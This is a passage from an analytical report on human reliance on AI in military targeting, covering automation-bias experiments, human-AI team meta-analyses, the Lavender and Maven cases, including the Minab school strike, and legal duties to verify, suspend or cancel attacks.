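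Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points on average, and people who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to the description. People were more likely to follow a human analyst than the algorithm when the source was described as well tested, but more likely to follow the algorithm when it was described as still in testing.

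The experiment measured reliance, which is not necessarily over-reliance. Its main measure counts changing a wrong answer after correct advice, which is an improvement, the same as changing a right answer after wrong advice. The 25 per cent peak therefore does not mean that people with a middling background were biased in a quarter of rounds. The average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing. Deferring is unlikely to make the answers of someone who can't do the task much worse, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a competent analyst would do.

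### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where enough of the aircraft was visible for participants to check the advice against the picture.

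| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the wrong answer after wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, counting only rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but only about half of those rounds can have contained wrong advice. The regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data. Leaving out the other rounds roughly doubles both rates, to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The margins of error are fairly wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for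 cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

These figures probably understate how often wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, because some participants had already answered wrongly and the advice matched their answer. During practice, cadets got 77 per cent of the pictures right and civilians 52 per cent. If both groups were as accurate in the test rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 per cent. This is a rough estimate because the test rounds were harder, but it suggests that the true gap between cadets and civilians is wider than the published one.

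The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But they count every unchanged answer after correct advice as aversion, apparently even when the answer was already right. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, the 229 cases of aversion would be nearly nine in ten of them. These cadets were good at the task, so in most of those cases they had probably kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, so it does not show that cadets rejected good advice 44 per cent of the time when they needed it.

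Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning. That may be true, but in the regression, none of background in AI, attitudes to AI or practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Any of several other differences between the groups might account for part of the gap. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The cadets took it three years later and received a little course credit. The cadets were also better at the task, and five practice pictures are a crude way to adjust for skill.

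Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, while the description made little difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so the result equally shows that cadets will trust a system more when told it has passed its tests.

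In both surveys, people answered before they saw the advice. An operator who starts from a machine's recommendation has no earlier answer to defend and may find it harder to form an independent one.

### Missed warnings among experts

The aircraft experiments could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Most of the evidence on omission comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect ones increased them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to give a necessary alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors than in a control condition without alerts. Many of the missed errors could have seriously harmed a patient.

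A machine's errors can mislead even experienced people. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they examined mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers found 71 per cent of the cancers the software failed to mark when working without it, but only 39 per cent when using it. They also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the software.

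The software's false alarms did much less damage. On healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the software and 21 per cent without it. A mark draws attention to a spot that the reader can then examine and dismiss, but nothing prompts a second look when there is no mark. For targeting, this suggests that software that fails to mark children or a clinic could be more dangerous than software that marks too many, if the crew has come to treat an unmarked scene as clear.

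Other experiments found that experts also accept false suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. It also reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that readers in a 2026 study from Milan followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

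The form of the advice may explain why false suggestions did so much more harm in Dratsch's experiment than false alarms did in Taib's. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a finished rating of how suspicious the whole mammogram was, so they could only agree or disagree. Taib and colleagues used software that marked places to look. This is only a guess, because the studies had so few readers and such different tasks, but a military experiment found a similar pattern. Salatino and colleagues summarise this experiment, a simulated command-and-control task that Ericka Rovira and colleagues reported in 2007. When highly reliable automation failed, people made fewer correct decisions if it had recommended what to do than if it had only supplied information.

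### Simulated decisions to kill

Forces have relied too heavily on automated identification in real operations. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Researchers use simulations because it is hard to know what the same crews would have done with less automation.

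In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reminded people that mistakes could kill children, then had them play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered it having and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

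The experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot contradicted them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In those rounds, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Participants were more likely to reverse when they were initially unsure or thought the robot intelligent. It made little difference whether the robot was physically present, or whether it looked human or like a box with a camera.

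When the robot's random opinion matched their own, participants kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time and became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the match was no evidence that they were right. This seems relevant to cases like the strike in Kabul, where a team already believed that it was following a bomber. Software output that happened to match that belief would have made the team surer without adding any evidence.

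Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, which is a little harsh on the participants. Nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right. The robot contradicted them half the time, which might have made them suspicious, but even a perfect robot would disagree half the time with someone who was only guessing. Participants' initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100, so many may have thought they were doing little better than guessing. They also could not check their answer, because the symbol had gone. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are unsure and have no means of checking. The researchers say that the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

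Advice can also influence how people weigh lives after they identify a target. Salatino and colleagues developed a task in which Belgian cadets saw a grid showing an enemy and groups of friendly troops. Leaving the enemy alone would lead to five friendly deaths, while attacking might kill more if friendly troops were close by. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes a similar task in which cadets played drone operators, helped by software that was either aggressive or conservative. The software's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds, and they reported feeling less responsible when they had it. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control, based on how long the gap between an action and its result seemed to them, suggested that they felt more in control with the advice in the difficult rounds.

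Human advisers can influence a person's judgement too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them how to divide losses between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When advised to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no control group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers kept asking. Still, a commander who judges proportionality after reading a machine's recommendation may be less independent than the procedure assumes, and replacing the machine with a staff officer might not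 help.

### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as an operator does when approving or rejecting a target.

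The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments. In telling birds apart, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent, but the two together were right only 69 per cent of the time.

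Each hotel review had only two possible answers, so whenever the person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. If their mistakes were unrelated, someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 88 per cent of the reviews right. The participants scored well below that because they could not tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the machine's. If so, the human check would be weakest where the machine outperforms the checker, which is also where a force has most reason to use the machine.

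Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, applied the same method to 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results were better where the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only small samples, so some of the details may be wrong. But the main finding is hard to dismiss because two almost entirely separate sets of studies agree on it.

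The two analyses had different results on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons made no measurable difference to combined performance. In the newer studies, people improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave reasons. This may be because language models give better explanations than older systems did, although experiments with explanations might also differ in other ways from those without.

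A higher score for the software doesn't by itself justify removing the person. Results varied greatly between experiments, few of which resembled targeting. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, whereas verification is mainly meant to prevent attacks on civilians. An operator who wrongly rejects some real targets but stops most attacks on civilians might lower the combined accuracy and still be worth having. To tell whether the person or the software is more accurate, a force also needs to know what its past targets actually were, and often it doesn't.

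### From experiments to real targeting

None of these experiments measured r or m for an operator in a real targeting cell. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft surveys and nearly a third of the time after the opening cases in Dratsch's experiment. If a real system is wrong less often, research on reliable automation suggests that its operators will defer to it more and be less likely to notice its errors. Operators also use a system for months, while most participants used one for less than an hour. Real campaigns add time pressure, which a later section covers.

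Other differences favour the operator. Professionals know their task better than the public does, and the cadets' results suggest that such people can be more resistant to bad advice. Operators can often ask for another camera angle or call the troops on the ground, which Holbrook's participants could not do. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator research in which making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

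Volunteers, however, have no reason to prefer one answer. The crew in Uruzgan wanted a strike, and the team in Kabul feared another bombing. People in that position might accept the machine's advice when it supports an attack and question it when it does not. This would combine automation bias with algorithm aversion, and both would make a mistaken attack more likely. Experiments that vary only the advice, and not which answer people prefer, can't detect this.

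The findings most likely to carry over are those that recur across tasks and among experts. People follow advice more when they are unsure, and they look less carefully where a machine has raised no alarm. Both would matter in the orchard strike. Suppose software had labelled the lorry a launcher with a score of 0.9, and the tired analyst had looked at the same picture and agreed. The commander would have had two opinions based on the same evidence. Calling the patrol to ask whether the local farms use irrigation pipe would have been a real check, because the answer did not depend on the picture.

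## What speed and the number of targets do to verification

Calling the patrol to ask about irrigation pipe might take ten minutes. A commander assessing one lorry can probably spare that time. A targeting cell with several hundred vehicles on its list may not have enough reviewers to spend ten minutes on each, even if all of them are skilled and ready to doubt the software.

### Minutes per target

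If reviewers do nothing but review, the average time they have is

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours × 60) / targets

Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes between them, which allows 9.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day. If two people review each target separately, each has 4.8 minutes. These figures are hypothetical, and they overstate the time available because real reviewers also take breaks, brief their replacements and wait for files.

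Wolf doubts that operators could retrace how complex software reached its answer in the time that military operations usually allow. A more realistic check is a "human plausibility test", in which the operator looks at the proposed target and some of the data behind it and judges whether the target seems right. Nine or ten minutes is long enough for that test, but not for sending a drone to get another angle or waiting until the lorry stops and someone lifts the tarpaulin.

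The cell could spend more time on some targets than on others. If a real check takes 45 minutes, the reviewers could check 213 of the 1,000 targets and approve the other 787 unchecked. If they miss one error in ten when they check, about 81 per cent of the software's errors would survive. If they could identify the most doubtful targets, and half of the errors were among the 213 they chose, 55 per cent would survive. They could also send the commander only the 213 targets they had checked, but the commander would then have to accept a much shorter list.

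The number of strikes in a day can overstate reviewers' workload, because staff may have months before a planned campaign to verify the targets for the opening night. But those early checks go out of date, and someone has to renew them before the attack.

### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The most detailed public account of reviewing targets at high speed comes from Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described how they chose targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

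According to the officers, the demand for names came before the automation. In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Intelligence staff cross-checked the evidence of each commander's rank, found his address and established when he was there. After 7 October the army extended home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, far more than the staff could investigate in the old way.

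Staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The officers said the only remaining check for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Officers could usually tell the target's sex from the voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and felt like only "a stamp of approval".

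Collecting the sample was sensible. If it contained 400 names, the sampling error was only about three percentage points either way. But the sample measured the quality of the list as a whole, while the duty of verification applies to the particular person about to be attacked. The check also looked for links to Hamas, which ran a government as well as an armed force, so a policeman might have counted as a correct result.

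The 90 per cent figure also did not hold once the army changed the threshold. B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and the system then began to list police officers and civil defence workers. The people a looser threshold adds are more likely to be civilians than those already on the list. In the earlier example of a force screening a million people, about 69 per cent of those added by moving from the 0.1 per cent threshold to the 1 per cent one are civilians, compared with 35 per cent of the whole list.

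Checking that the target was male removed women from the list, but it missed every civilian man who was wrongly listed, however carefully the officer listened.

A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, which the air force then bombed, usually at night. B. said that most mistakes happened because the wanted man had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person's home instead. In other cases the army bombed a home while the target was out, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was there. What officers checked seems to have mattered as much as how long they spent checking. If they had used the same 20 seconds to compare the voice with a recording of the wanted man, where they had one, they could have caught some of the most common errors.

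The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people the IDF may attack. An analyst must examine each proposed target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also requires a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant replaced that assessment and saved time. The document does not mention the Where's Daddy? system.

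A Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, published in December 2024 and drawing on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, supports parts of both accounts. Many analysts did have to vet the software's recommendations, which took them between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, they needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male.

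All three accounts agree that Israel used Lavender to sort intelligence on people in Gaza, and that a person had to approve each target. They disagree about what the software did and what the approval involved. The journalists have the better evidence about the software. In an April 2024 statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the IDF denied having any system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which a colonel who headed an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool for finding dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said. The colonel did not name Lavender, and added that people make the decisions.

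The dispute over human review is harder to settle. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the accounts are partly compatible, and that the legal problem lies in what happens after the machine's initial analysis. Both accounts may be accurate, because the IDF describes its written procedures while the officers describe their practice. An army can require an independent examination but put its staff under so much pressure that they skip it. If the Washington Post's sources are right, the IDF also relaxed the requirement itself.

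The public does not know how many people the army attacked out of the 37,000, how many reviews took 20 seconds and how many took hours, or how often a reviewer rejected a name. The IDF's account gives none of these figures. Without them, nobody outside the army can work out how many civilians the reviewers saved or failed to save.

The length of the list may not have forced anyone to review names in 20 seconds. The Washington Post puts the targeting centre's staff at about 300 soldiers. If all of them had reviewed names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 in a little over two weeks. They also had other work, including targets from the Habsora system, so it would have taken much longer. But the short checks reflected priorities as much as a shortage of people. The officers mostly complained of a daily demand for more targets, and one defended the checks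 by saying that junior militants were not worth the staff time.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The American case for faster targeting rests partly on a comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 paper by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. According to the paper, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use the Maven Smart System to match the targeting operation of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If everyone worked one eight-hour shift, 2,000 people could spend a total of 16 hours on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend 9.6 minutes.

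Much of the reduction in staff probably did not weaken verification, because large staffs spend a lot of their time copying coordinates between systems and looking for files, which software does better. But the comparison covers staff and output, not how many civilian objects ended up on the target list, so it does not show whether the corps cut only clerical work or some of the checking too.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including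 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

American intelligence had listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Three people told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's targeting software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

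In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists the reported causes as outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, Palantir's AI system. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

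Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Former military officials had told Semafor in March that people, not AI, caused the disaster, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a human probably made the final decision. All of these claims could be true even if people relied too much on the software. Software can work exactly as its makers intended and still pass on a wrong entry, and a person can make the final decision without checking that entry.

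The official findings would help, but the Pentagon has not published them. The broadcaster KEYT reported on its site that investigators sent them to U.S. Central Command in April, and that an official told CNN the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg learned that officials meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor found the report still unpublished on 26 November.

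Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. They have not said publicly whether anyone reviewed the school site individually before the attack, for how long, or with what pictures. The role of particular Maven components is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was one of these components, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had any role in the strike, according to The Next Web.

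The wrong entry was years old, so speed did not create it. A slow campaign with the same unconnected databases could have hit the same building, just as several rounds of review did not prevent the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Software that had matched the 2019 note to the target list might have prevented the strike. The bypassed warnings are better evidence that speed harmed verification. If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the weakness in the data, and officials went ahead because checking would have slowed them down.

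### Whether faster software leaves more time for checking

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to check that the targets are legitimate. The IDF argues instead that the software does the sorting, which lets people concentrate on assessment and verification. This is plausible. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises the Israeli systems but accepts that machine processing could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate. A former Israeli officer told the Washington Post that image recognition had cut the time needed to search satellite photographs from a week to 30 minutes.

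The same software can have either effect. Suppose that preparing a file on a target takes 90 minutes and checking it takes 30, so 20 reviewers can handle 80 targets a day. Software then cuts preparation to five minutes.

| | Minutes per target | Spent on preparation | Left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 targets, no software | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 80 targets, with software | 120 | 5 | 115 |
| 274 targets, with software | 35 | 5 | 30 |
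| 1,000 targets, with software | 9.6 | 5 | 4.6 |

If the commander still wants 80 targets, the reviewers have almost four times as long to check each one. The number of targets can rise to 274 before each check gets shorter than it was. At 1,000 targets, the reviewers have less than five minutes for each, even though the software works just as well.

Software alone can safely raise the number of targets only up to a limit. In the example, checking originally took a quarter of the reviewers' time, so even if preparation became instant, they could handle at most four times as many targets, or 320 a day. More generally, if checking takes a fraction f of the work, the same staff can increase their output by a factor of at most 1/f without checking each target less.

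Real increases have been much larger. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. The original staff could have kept up and checked as thoroughly as before only if checking had previously taken no more than about one minute in every twelve hours of their work. The army added people, and reviewers presumably rejected some of the machine's suggestions, so Kohavi's figures do not prove that checks became shorter. But they make it hard to believe that faster preparation alone made the increase possible.

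The reports from Gaza and Iran mostly support Feldstein. Officers in Gaza described using the time they saved to find more people to attack, and no force has published figures showing that it used the time to check each target for longer. This evidence is one-sided, since reporters seldom investigate an attack that a careful reviewer stopped. Still, the IDF could publish how long its analysts spent on each target and how many targets they rejected without naming anyone, and it has not done so.

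Whether software gives a force more or less time to check targets depends first on whether the force keeps the people whose time the software saves. The Washington Post reports that before the Gaza war, Israel's signals intelligence unit cut its Arabic specialists while hiring engineers. An internal audit found that some of the unit's language software misunderstood key slang. Reviewers who do not know Arabic cannot catch such mistakes, however much time they have. The Pentagon had also cut civilian-protection staff before the Minab strike, and its own review reportedly lists their absence among the causes.

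Quotas can use up any time saved. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets". Another of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system without orders, because the number of attacks had fallen. If a force must keep up its rate of attack after using up its best targets, it will turn to weaker ones, which need more checking. The American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly warned Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. It is not publicly known whether American standards slipped as the list ran down.

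Haste can also lead a force to use a less accurate check. A soldier told the Washington Post about a plan to bomb some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how full the buildings were by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider the strike. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The soldier thought that calling the residents, as the army might have done without the software, would have been slower but more accurate.

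Lack of feedback makes these problems harder to correct. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli army had a process for correcting its model while it was in use.

The strongest reason for haste is that delay can also kill civilians. A rocket crew that escapes while an analyst looks for another picture may fire on a town. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues more broadly in the Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy weapons, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. That could be right, but it assumes that the strikes hit real military targets and that hitting more of them ends the war sooner. In Iran, hitting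 13,000 targets in a month did not end the war, and the fighting was still going on in late November.

The argument from urgency is also much stronger for some targets than for others. When a launcher is about to fire or drive away, the enemy sets the deadline. The building hit in Minab on 28 February could not move, and the United States chose the date and size of the opening attack. The note about the site was almost seven years old by then. If reviewers had only minutes to check the site that day, the planners had caused the shortage of time, and they could have left the building for the second day or the second week.

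## Cancelling or suspending an attack that is under way

The planners of the Minab strike could have postponed it to check the site. Once a bomb is falling, the pilot has only the seconds before impact to correct a mistake, but the cancellation duty in Article 57(2)(b) still applies.

### Who must stop, and what they must know

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that this duty binds only people with "the authority and the practical possibility" to stop the attack. Switzerland at first accepted Article 57(2), including this duty, only for commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. Sassòli and Quintin think the duty obviously binds only people who are able to stop the attack, but they do not accept that rank matters. In their view, anyone who can stop an attack and realises that it is unlawful must do so, because carrying on would mean deliberately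 attacking civilians.

The duty to cancel an attack because of excessive harm is harder to apply low in the chain of command. Its critics argue that a tank driver cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the middle of a coordinated operation. If an army is destroying every bridge over a river, the advantage comes from destroying them all, and a driver who considers only one bridge may wrongly think the harm excessive. Quéguiner accepts that this is difficult but rejects the conclusion that the driver may simply follow orders. A driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least hold fire until they have left, or ask for confirmation of the order.

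The drafters discussed how much the attacker must know. Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", and later said it understood "apparent" to mean "becoming aware". Sassòli and Quintin conclude that the duty arises only when attackers become fully aware that the attack is unlawful, and that carelessness falls under the duty to verify instead. Quéguiner's example of the red cross on the roof implies a lower standard, because the aircrew must stop even though the building may still be a command centre.

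The treaty's distinction between suspending and cancelling an attack helps to reconcile these views. Before release, suspending an attack may delay it by only a few minutes, so moderate doubt is reason enough. Once the bomb is falling, the attack can't be paused while somebody checks the target, and the pilot has to either divert the bomb or let it hit. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for diverting it, though wasting a bomb is still a small loss compared with killing a family.

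A mistake can also be apparent to one person and not to another. In the Uruzgan attack, the screeners in Florida saw children while the crew in Nevada saw fighters. The clause does not specify whose awareness counts. In a criminal trial of the pilot, only the pilot's knowledge would matter. For state responsibility, there is a good case for counting what anyone involved in the attack knew, since otherwise a force could avoid the duty by preventing its analysts from talking to the crew.

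NATO carried out this duty, though late, during its bombing of a refugee convoy in Kosovo on 14 April 1999. After a series of attacks, the planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to check. Its pilot reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and the planners cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but adds that the planners may still be liable, because they should have had these doubts before the first bombs fell.

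### Whether the attacker must keep watching

If the duty to cancel arises only once the mistake is apparent, an attacker who looks away from the screen after releasing a bomb cannot breach it. The duty to verify may not apply after release, because Sari describes it as lasting until the engagement begins. On a narrow reading of both duties, nobody has to watch the lorry during the thirty seconds the bomb takes to fall.

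The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It argues that a continuing duty to cancel makes sense only if instructions given in advance are not enough. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) supports the same conclusion.

Some states resist anything like a duty of permanent supervision. According to a UN transcript, Turkey told the expert group on autonomous weapons that references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. But a pilot can watch a picture already on the screen without exercising constant control. The ICRC's reading seems right at least where the attacker has a picture and can still stop the weapon. Watching may not be feasible where it would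 take a second drone that is needed elsewhere.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack lasts until nobody can change the outcome, which may be well after launch. At a briefing in April 1999, NATO described a pilot who had fired a guided weapon at a radar and then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

### Pilots, drone operators, gunners and missiles

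How much the duty can achieve depends on what attackers can see after launch and what they can still stop.

| Attacker | View of the target after launch | What the attacker can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a guided bomb | Live picture, perhaps while flying under fire | The bomb, until it is too close to divert |
| Remote drone operator | Slightly delayed picture, in safety | The bomb, but the command also takes time to arrive |
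| Artillery crew | Usually none, so the crew depends on an observer | Only the shells it has not yet fired |
| User of a weapon that cannot be recalled | Perhaps a picture from another source | Nothing |

Boothby's *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack* (2013) asks whether having no pilot on board makes it easier or harder to comply with the law. The answer depends on whether a pilot on board would have seen more and whether enemy fire would have distracted that pilot. Sassòli and Quintin mostly favour the drone, which can watch a target for hours without endangering its operator. The crew in Uruzgan had both time and safety and still misread the convoy, so these advantages help only a crew that is willing to change its mind.

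An artillery crew can stop a bombardment, though it cannot call back a shell it has fired. If an observer sees children after the first salvo, the crew must not fire the second. The crew relies on the observer for this information, so compliance depends on the observer radioing the crew and the crew obeying immediately.

Some Tomahawk cruise missiles fly for about 100 minutes, long enough for an empty school to fill with pupils. Sassòli and Quintin argue that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on whether the missile's design lets anyone abort or divert it. If it does not, the attacker has to make sure before launch that the facts about the target will stay true for the whole flight. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may also require the attacker to use a different weapon if one is feasible and would let a person intervene in time to spare civilians.

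### A time budget for stopping

To divert a bomb in flight, someone has to notice a change, understand what it means, decide to act and transmit a command, and then the bomb has to turn far enough away. The time the bomb needs for this sets the deadline for the earlier steps. If a bomb can move sideways at an average of 20 metres per second and has to land 100 metres from the lorry, it must start turning at least five seconds before impact.

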